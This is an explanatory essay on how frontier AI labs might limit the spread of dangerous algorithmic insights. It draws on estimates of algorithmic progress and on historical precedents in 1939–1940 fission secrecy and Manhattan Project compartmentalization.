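# Controlling the spread of dangerous algorithmic insights inside frontier AI labs

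## What an algorithmic insight is and why it is hard to contain

An algorithmic insight is a technique or design know-how that significantly improves AI systems, for instance by making them cheaper to train or more capable. Algorithms are one of the three main inputs to modern AI, alongside data and computing power ("compute"). Large data centres cost billions of dollars and take years to build, but one person can sometimes pass on an insight in a single conversation.

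Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, therefore have to decide which of their own employees may learn an insight whose spread would be dangerous. This is difficult because the people best placed to test and apply the insight could also pass it on, and because experts disagree about which insights are dangerous. Physicists, code-breakers and manufacturers faced versions of the same problem long before AI companies did.

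### What counts as an insight

The definition above follows one from RAND, a US policy research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts insights by whether they apply to pretraining, post-training or inference. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training turns this predictor into something people can use. Inference is running the finished model.

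The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is a training insight. It is a network design in which the model weighs the other words in a passage when it interprets or predicts any one of them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the LSTM, an older design, would have needed about 77 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 2017 levels of compute. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a post-training insight in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Quantization, an inference insight, means storing the model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs less memory and runs faster.

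Know-how about data also counts as algorithmic insight, although the datasets themselves do not. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient over the period, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They warn that large models may gain less from careful filtering, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. Still, a lab that guarded its network designs but talked freely about how it cleans text could give away a good part of its lead.

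RAND's definition covers both the idea and the working implementation. It excludes model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and general knowledge that is already public.

### How insights differ from model weights

A model's weights are stored in files, so a lab can keep them on a few servers, restrict who may copy them and watch for large transfers. An insight is harder to contain because it is spread across source code, design documents, chat threads, experiment logs and the memories of the people who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey an insight. Employees can also remember a method after the lab revokes their access to the files.

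A thief who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model at once without doing any research, whereas a stolen insight provides no model to run but can be applied to one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an adversary that had obtained RLHF before its publication and could have used it to improve every language model it trained from then on.

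That advantage depends on whether the thief has the chips, data and engineers to carry out the training recipe. A group without them would have little direct use for the recipe, but might sell it to someone better equipped. Weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them, so RAND treats protecting the weights as a precondition for protecting insights.

### What makes an insight hard to protect

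How easily an insight leaks depends most obviously on its size, and a large one has some natural protection. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training recipe that the company, a small AI developer, says is more than ten times as compute-efficient as leading open-weight base models (models whose weights anyone may download). The gain came from tens of separate changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Magic tested each change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute. Someone who overheard one change would get only a fraction of the gain and would not know which of the others mattered.

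Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, was small enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

A lab has more control over how many people need access to an insight than over the insight's other properties, but limiting access is also the protection that hinders research most. Research teams often need broad access to training insights because people have to implement them, find out what breaks and try again. Each additional person is another possible source of a leak, which here means any unauthorized disclosure of the insight, whether through carelessness, a departing employee or espionage.

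How a recipe can be stolen depends on where it is stored. If it exists as code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, someone can get it by hacking, by stealing the document or by asking a developer a friendly question at a conference. Locking down the code repository leaves the other routes open.

Outsiders can infer some insights just by using a model. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model, but anyone who used a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, could see the basic idea. That idea was also valuable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three of them, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as earlier ones. Several changes in training and inference arrived together, so Epoch AI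 could not credit the speed-up to one technique. A lab can keep the details of such an insight secret, but outsiders can still see which direction of research to pursue.

Two further properties determine how much an insight is worth to somebody else. The first is transferability, or how well it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. This can depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10 per cent in a small training run but makes training four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a real case, in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows from 7.9-fold at a modest performance target to 29-fold at a more demanding one. The choice of optimizer, by contrast, makes about the same difference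 at every scale. A scale-dependent insight is therefore worth far more to a rival with large data centres than to a small group, and a small-scale test may understate its value.

Insights also differ in shelf life, which is how long they give an advantage before something better supersedes them or another group discovers them independently. No security measure prevents independent discovery. Some insights keep their value for weeks and others for years. A lab that builds elaborate barriers around a technique with a shelf life of two months has probably wasted its effort.

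### How fast algorithms improve

An insight's shelf life depends on the general pace of progress, which is hard to measure. The usual estimate, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of roughly 2.8 per year. An earlier measurement from image recognition found slower progress. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a 97.7 per cent fall between 2012 and 2019 in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, which is a halving about every 15 months. Training compute at the frontier has also grown about fivefold a year. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, has thus grown more than tenfold a year.

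A newer estimate uses prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the part due to algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, where competition keeps prices close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about threefold a year. This resembles the historical figure, but it concerns the cost of running models, not training them, so it supports that figure less than it appears to.

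In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates, including this one, and arrived at about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 7.5. Existing sources disagree by an order of magnitude, and rumours from inside the labs run as high as tenfold. Davidson guesses that the rumoured figures come from dividing the compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model by the compute this year's model used. Because this year's model is usually also bigger, and some insights work better at scale, the result counts gains that are partly due to hardware as algorithmic progress.

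In November 2026 OpenAI released internal data on the pretraining of its models since GPT-3.5, expressed as log-perplexity (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it.

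OpenAI's chart has no axis for training compute, as Raschka points out, so it mixes better algorithms with bigger training runs and can't establish that insights now arrive seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests the speedup came because OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with more compute. The record also omits everything after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same, although the later model was far more useful. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining still improved about half as fast as the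 best open-weight models overall. Post-training and inference insights probably account for much of that improvement.

A threefold annual efficiency gain is a reasonable working figure, though the uncertainty is wide and there is some reason to think the current pace is higher. Labs can also use this figure to roughly convert an efficiency gain into months of lead.

### Three meanings of "dangerous"

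An insight may be dangerous because it helps a rival or a hostile state to catch up. Better algorithms can make up for chips that a country cannot buy. For example, the V3 and R1 models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, rivalled leading American models on several tests with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the compute. Algorithmic innovations explain part of that saving, but the case is often overstated. DeepSeek still needed substantial hardware, on which outside analysts estimate it spent well over $500 million in total. Its widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run.

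Another worry is that an insight puts a harmful capability, such as help with building weapons of mass destruction, within more people's reach. Here Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and inference methods, because a small team can apply them cheaply to an already public model. General efficiency gains also widen access by making training cheaper. Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly half a million dollars.

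The last meaning does not require a leak. An insight may speed up AI development until safety work cannot keep pace, particularly once AI systems do much of the research themselves. Tadepalli models when such research would accelerate without more chips or people. AI must take over research tasks quickly enough, and its efficiency at those tasks must also grow faster than the research effort that produces the growth. His central estimates of these two growth rates, in logarithmic units per year, are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research effort. Their ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he does not call this a probability. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

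On that model, efficiency insights are close to the deciding factor. A lab that keeps one perfectly secret but uses it in its own automated research has addressed the risks from rival states and would-be weapon makers, but has done nothing to prevent runaway acceleration.

### Whether to restrict general efficiency gains at all

Few people would publish a technique whose main use is to help design a pathogen, but most insights make AI cheaper or better for all uses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on whether to spread or control these general-purpose insights, a question they call "highly contested".

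The case for letting algorithmic insights spread rests partly on their benefits. An efficiency gain that helps a rival also lowers the price of medical and scientific uses, and widens access to good models beyond a few rich companies. Some insights directly improve safety. RLHF made models easier to steer as well as more useful, and every developer could use it because its inventors published it. There is also reason to distrust labs' judgement about which insights are dangerous. The spread of a general improvement nearly always hurts the company that found it, whether or not it hurts anyone else, so a lab has a commercial motive to describe its trade secrets as hazards.

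Secrecy also hampers outside oversight. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki, by contrast, published OpenAI's record. He acknowledged that it would give competitors a clearer picture, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own curve. Both companies published measurements but not the methods behind them, so this argument supports openness about the rate of progress more than about techniques.

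Publication is irreversible, whereas a lab that withholds an insight can still release it later. This is a good reason to pause before publishing, but a weaker one for keeping a general efficiency gain secret indefinitely, because the benefit of secrecy steadily shrinks as others rediscover the insight independently.

### Knowing, publishing and using

Arguments about restriction often conflate decisions that a lab can make separately. It can limit publication, keeping a technique out of papers and talks even if every researcher in the building knows it. It can also limit use, so that nobody may train a model with the technique yet. Pachocki's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss would restrict use. A lab would not train past a given level until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone, however many people knew how to go further.

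The lab can also limit who knows about an insight by applying a need-to-know rule, so that people learn only what their own work requires. This decision affects leaks most directly, and it is the hardest to make well because it restricts colleagues who would otherwise talk freely and who may need the insight without realising it. Limiting who knows about an insight does not by itself control its use. An engineer can launch a training run that contains a secret method without knowing how the method works, and a few fully informed people can use a dangerous insight that the rest of the company has never heard of.

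## Physicists who withheld fission results, 1939–1940

In 1939 a few physicists tried to stop the publication of results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Trusted laboratories would still share everything with one another. No law backed the physicists, so they relied on self-censorship, an agreement among researchers to withhold results. The attempt collapsed in April 1939, but much the same people succeeded in the summer of 1940. The difference between the two attempts bears on how far a frontier lab can rely on voluntary restraint.

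### Why the number of neutrons mattered

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two and release energy, a process called fission that European scientists identified at the end of 1938. If the splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, these can split other nuclei and keep the process going as a chain reaction. Some neutrons always escape or are absorbed without causing fission, so the number released per fission determines what share can be lost before the reaction dies out. If each fission releases two neutrons, at least half must cause another fission, but if it releases 3.5, fewer than a third need to. The figure is about 2.5, but in early 1939 nobody had measured it, and physicists could not tell whether a reactor or a bomb was possible.

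### Szilard's plan and Fermi's objection

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a nuclear reaction that could sustain one. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), traces Szilard's plan for secrecy to a 1935 letter to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He also patented the chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

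Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted the patent for profit, and found secrecy alien to science. They were right about the physics, since none of the mechanisms he then had in mind would have worked. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says that colleagues were perhaps right to see Szilard as a kind of crank at this stage. Szilard gave up in December 1938 and asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard about fission and cancelled the request.

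By then he was in New York, and it was too late to hide fission itself. Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi had announced the discovery at a Washington conference on 26 January 1939. The next day, John Dunning's group at Columbia University agreed to keep its own observation of fission "rigorously quiet", as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) report from Dunning's notebook, but a newspaper ran the discovery on its front page the day after that. Nobody had yet counted the neutrons that fission releases, so that result could still be kept secret.

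Szilard asked a Columbia colleague, Isidor Rabi, to put the case for secrecy to Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there. Fermi's reply was "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that he and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote when the outcome may kill you. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while he took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

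### The attempt of spring 1939

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he correctly believed to be working on fission, that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on the subject. He made no definite request, but said he would send a cable if he and his colleagues agreed on any steps, and invited Joliot's opinion in the meantime. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski waited some weeks. When no cable came, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published a note in *Nature* in mid-March. It established that fission releases neutrons, though not how many.

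By then, two teams at Columbia had also seen these neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met Fermi in Washington and pressed him to hold the papers back. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but after a long argument he agreed to abide by the majority's wish and arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely.

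When news of the French note arrived almost immediately, Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons fission released. He also thought that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because they could read his results without him seeing theirs. Fermi and Szilard let George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decide whether to publish.

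While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends worked out a scheme for delaying publication. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, proposed it to his close friend Halban in a telegram on 31 March. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, so the submission date would establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Authors would meanwhile send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. This priority dating separated credit for a discovery from its publication, so physicists had less to lose by staying silent.

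Support came quickly. According to Badash and colleagues, those who agreed included a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, the *Physical Review*'s editor John Tate, the British physicists John Cockcroft and Patrick Blackett, and Bohr. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to clear its results with him before publishing.

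A reporting error then damaged the plan in Paris. On 24 February Science Service, an American science news agency, had reported that Richard Roberts's group at the Carnegie Institution had seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which the fragments emit some seconds after fission, in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. On 16 March the agency wrongly described the French result as a confirmation of the Carnegie one. Weart thinks the French very likely saw this second release, which made it seem that the important facts were already leaking in America. Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard replied that Roberts's result was harmless and that Roberts's group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot answered that he thought they should publish now.

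Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official history, attributes the refusal to a slightly different cause, a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. The French named the Science Service report in the cables, which supports Weart's version.

Pegram now decided in favour of publication. One reason, Szilard later learned, was that Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they had already spread. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and pledged him to secrecy. Pegram also did not know how many laboratories Szilard's friends had already persuaded to withhold results. A shared record of who had agreed and who knew the Columbia results would have corrected both mistakes.

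On 7 April the French physicists sent *Nature* their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, and it appeared on 22 April. The figure was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Governments reacted within days. On 24 April Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, two physical chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. Five days later a conference under the Reich Ministry of Education decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. By then a British minister had asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could. Soviet physicists also noticed the paper, though it is less certain that it prompted official work in the Soviet Union.

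### The French reasons for refusing

On principle, Joliot had little sympathy for secrecy. He and his colleagues also believed, as Bohr and Fermi did, that a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all. That view was sensible while everyone assumed a bomb would consist of tons of natural uranium. Their other reasons were practical, and we can check them against later events.

The French found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, and they expected whoever broke it to overtake them. The pact had more support than they thought. The main groups in America and Britain had agreed to it by early April, and only Columbia was doing a comparable experiment. But the French had no way of knowing this, and Fermi's letter gave them every reason to think that he would publish first. The pact was also only days old, and Fermi already wanted to leave it.

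The low standing of the people asking made matters worse. As far as the French knew, the scheme came from two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart suggests the French might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. This would have been easy to arrange, since Bohr had agreed to go along with the scheme and Fermi had held back his own paper for a time.

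Money was a more serious objection. Joliot's group hoped to develop industrial nuclear power and feared that funds would be harder to raise if others announced the discoveries first. Priority dating would have protected their claim among physicists in the long run, but it would have done little to help them impress a funder that year, and Weisskopf offered nothing in his telegram to make up for the loss.

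The French also thought that copies passing privately between four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and that scientists there already understood why chain reactions mattered. The evidence on this is mixed. German physicists did understand the subject, and in June 1939 Siegfried Flügge published a review in Berlin that described the prospect of an exceedingly violent explosion. Yet Harteck and Groth approached the War Office in response to the French figure, so withholding it would probably have gained some time. A Soviet spy obtained a secret British report on the bomb in 1941, despite wartime controls much stricter than any Szilard had proposed, but German physicists evidently never learned of a 1940 American measurement that would have exposed an error of their own.

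### Why self-censorship held in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to print fission papers. Szilard turned to the government, which had set up an advisory committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. Younger men at Columbia had objected to secrecy, and Szilard told Briggs that a physicist "who has not yet made a name for himself" should not have to give up publication without compensation. He suggested supplementing the physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund. A year without publishing would have hurt a graduate student's career far more than that of Fermi, who had a Nobel Prize.

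Briggs's committee did not take up the idea. At its meeting on 27 April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen suggested that the scientists censor themselves as much as they thought necessary. Around the same time, Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

Szilard had also withheld a paper in February, in which he calculated that a uranium-graphite reactor would probably work. He had a second motive, which he explains in *The Intellectual Migration*. He meant to publish unless the government both asked him not to and took some action on uranium. Einstein mentioned the paper in a letter that reached the White House, the committee met again, and its members asked Szilard to defer publication.

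The next result withheld concerned carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and the moderator must absorb almost none of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. When Szilard, a colleague, suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. But he complied when Pegram, who headed his department and had chosen publication the year before, asked him not to publish.

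In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a copy of a paper on uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Turner predicted that neutrons in a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard's reply implied that there was an official effort to withhold papers, although none yet existed, and he persuaded Turner to have the journal delay publication.

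The *Physical Review* still printed one sensitive paper on 15 June, a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. Weart reports that they had not connected their work on new elements with the fission problem. Their letter was sensitive largely because of Turner's paper, which the journal held but had not published. Authors who have not seen withheld work cannot reliably judge whether their own papers reveal part of it.

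Protests from as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who was already organising a remedy. Breit had proposed censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. The council set up a committee on publications, and Breit became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any fission paper that might be unsafe to print. He usually posted copies to the other members for comment and told the editor what they had decided. They cleared some papers as harmless and withheld the rest, which went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement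 of the authors' public spirit.

Breit chose reviewers informally. In the American Institute of Physics' 1975 interview *Gregory Breit*, he recalled that he trusted his correspondents without official clearance, and that he left out Szilard because some people were prejudiced against him. Briggs had already said that spring that the matter was too secret to invite Szilard and Fermi to a meeting about their own work, though both attended after Einstein's intermediary protested. When a subject becomes secret, the people who know most about it can be excluded, especially if they are foreign or unpopular.

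Several things had changed since 1939, most obviously the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". German troops were overrunning France as he wrote. The organisers also needed fewer people to agree. French and British physicists had already stopped publishing, and by June 1940, according to Smyth, nearly all American work on the chain reaction was at Columbia. Almost every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, so a few editors could enforce the rule. The request also now came from a national scientific body rather than two refugees. Because these changes came together, nobody can say whether Breit's committee would have worked without the war.

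Breit's promise of later credit was largely kept, though the wait was long. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that Tate sent 18 withheld letters and articles to the printer in March 1946. Two of them, submitted in January and March 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium. McMillan, whose neptunium letter had caused the protests, co-wrote the first. He and Glenn Seaborg shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so the five-year delay did not deprive them of recognition, though a less successful scientist might have found it harder to bear.

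### What the secrecy gained

Weart suggests that publishing Fermi and Anderson's figure for carbon's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons, and abandoned it as a moderator. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. If they had seen Fermi and Anderson's figure, they would have had good reason to check their own. However, secrecy protected this result only because the Germans made a mistake. If they had measured carbon correctly, they would have discovered the result themselves within a year.

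Even a working reactor probably would not have given Germany a bomb. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The historian David Holloway gives some of these reasons in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The German physicists were divided, and their project employed perhaps 1,000 people. When the armaments minister Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, whereas the American bomb cost about $2 billion. Secrecy about carbon may well have closed off Germany's best route to a reactor, but there is little sign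 that it prevented a German bomb.

The same secrecy misled allies. Members of the French team who escaped to England in 1940 were still committed to deuterium, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thinks Fermi and Anderson's result could have led them to a different approach too. English laboratories would have received the manuscript under the 1939 scheme.

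Even a careful physicist could misjudge whether a result was safe to publish. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham, wrote a mathematical paper on critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Badash and colleagues recount that he hesitated to publish it but went ahead because he thought a bomb would require separating large amounts of uranium-235, the rare form that fissions readily, which seemed improbable. By the following spring he and Otto Frisch had calculated that a few kilograms would be enough. According to Atomic Heritage Foundation's interview with Holloway, the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used Peierls's published method in 1941 to reach a similar figure, 10 kilograms.

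Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign's direct success was modest. He said its main legacy was getting physicists to think about security and creating their first serious system for reviewing publications on security grounds. The government later absorbed that system into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The scientists who set up the review system expected it to be temporary.

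### Silence as a clue

Withholding papers can itself give information away. In late 1939 American physicists could already see that German articles on fission were becoming scarce. The better-known case is that of Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he tried to follow uranium research while serving as an air force lieutenant, noticed that articles on it had disappeared from foreign journals, and inferred that other countries were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to officials and scientists about this in 1941 and 1942, and to Stalin in April 1942.

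Peierls accepted this account when he reviewed Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books in 1995, and Flerov's conclusion was correct. Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter to Stalin would have made a difference by itself, because Soviet spies had supplied much stronger evidence, though some versions of the story treat Flerov's letters as decisive. The stolen British report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, had reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. Soviet leaders did nothing with it at first; the German army was advancing on the city, and the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria suspected a trick. On 28 September 1942, Stalin signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, which Holloway attributes to further intelligence about German work. The archive's introduction to a later letter from Kurchatov,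 the scientific head of the Soviet project, credits both intelligence and pressure from Soviet scientists. Flerov's letters may have been part of that pressure, but the evidence does not support the claim that missing papers started the Soviet bomb project.

The secrecy hid the methods much better than it hid the interest in fission. Flerov could infer from the silence that a project existed, but not that carbon works as a moderator or that reactors make plutonium. Breit had named his subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, but the secrecy was still conspicuous. The National Academy of Sciences publicly announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific journals, and TIME reported that the *Physical Review* now had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

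## Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

By the time the US Army took over the American bomb programme in 1942, government rules had replaced the physicists' voluntary secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, relied above all on compartmentalization, dividing secret knowledge so that each person learned only part of it. He allowed a partial exception at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The most damaging Soviet spies worked there, but the worst of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave away mainly what he had learned in his own job.

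### Groves's need-to-know rule

The civilian committee that oversaw uranium research from June 1940 had already adopted strict compartmentalization, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. In practice the civilians applied it mostly to research groups. Groves took command in the autumn of 1942 and, according to Goldberg (1995) in *Big Science*, was appalled by the laboratories' lax secrecy. He extended compartmentalization to almost everything the project did.

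The Manhattan Project's regulations allowed employees to have information only if they needed it to do their jobs, and only as much of it as the job required. Managers were to divide staff into small teams, and no team could inspect or discuss another's work. The Army also split up factory blueprints so that nobody could work out a plant's purpose from one set. It told firms not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and it had plant managers spread their orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

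The historian Alex Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 per cent of Manhattan Project employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon, according to *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of his history of nuclear secrecy. At one of the plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what the plant made. Security officers could not tell most staff why secrecy mattered, so they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the troops.

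High rank did not entitle officials to know about the project. By the summer of 1944 only seven members of Congress had been officially briefed, and Harry Truman learned of the project only when he became president in April 1945. Groves was guarding against political interference as well as enemy spies. Wellerstein notes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that project leaders feared Congress because it could cut off their funding, whereas Germany probably could not have stopped the work even if it had known about it. Compartmentalization therefore also shielded a $2 billion project from scrutiny.

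Separate laboratories still had to cooperate, and did so under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves settled one between Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which designed reactors for making plutonium. The two sites could exchange only information that would benefit work at both. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and required them to use formal reports, secret letters or visits. It excluded certain information on reactors, weapons and schedules. For the most sensitive matters, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Unforeseen exchanges required permission from Groves or his district engineer.

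Scientists found some of the compartmentalization rules absurd. Henry Smyth, who later wrote the project's official history, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself because he ran two divisions, as Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*.

### Groves's reasons

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He wrote that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". He wanted to keep knowledge from every other nation, including allies. British scientists found that the Americans used the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them.

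He also believed that the rule improved people's work by making them "stick to their knitting". In his view, the project existed to produce a weapon, and scientists who got involved in other groups' problems were satisfying their curiosity to the project's detriment.

The historian Stanley Goldberg disagreed with the many later accounts that portray Groves as a small-minded bureaucrat who got in the scientists' way. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) argues that Groves understood that the scientists' contributions were crucial but only one of many critical components. The project employed over 160,000 people at its peak, most of them not in research. In a profile by Isenstein (1995), *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, Goldberg credits Groves with a genius for putting large organisations together. Groves divided an enormous task into manageable pieces and reassembled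 them, and the project built the bomb in less than three years.

If Goldberg is right, compartments often followed divisions that the work needed anyway. A pipefitter at Oak Ridge lost little by not knowing about bomb design. The argument is weaker for research, where nobody can say in advance which facts a group will need. Groves's claim about efficiency is also his own retrospective judgement, and he had no comparable project without compartments to test it against.

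### The exception at Los Alamos

The government built Los Alamos on an isolated mesa partly because it thought secret work was too likely to leak from universities. In February 1943, the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) made Oppenheimer, as director, responsible both for reaching the scientific goals at the earliest possible date and for the secrecy of his civilian staff and their families. He would therefore have to answer for delays as well as leaks, whereas a security officer would usually answer only for leaks.

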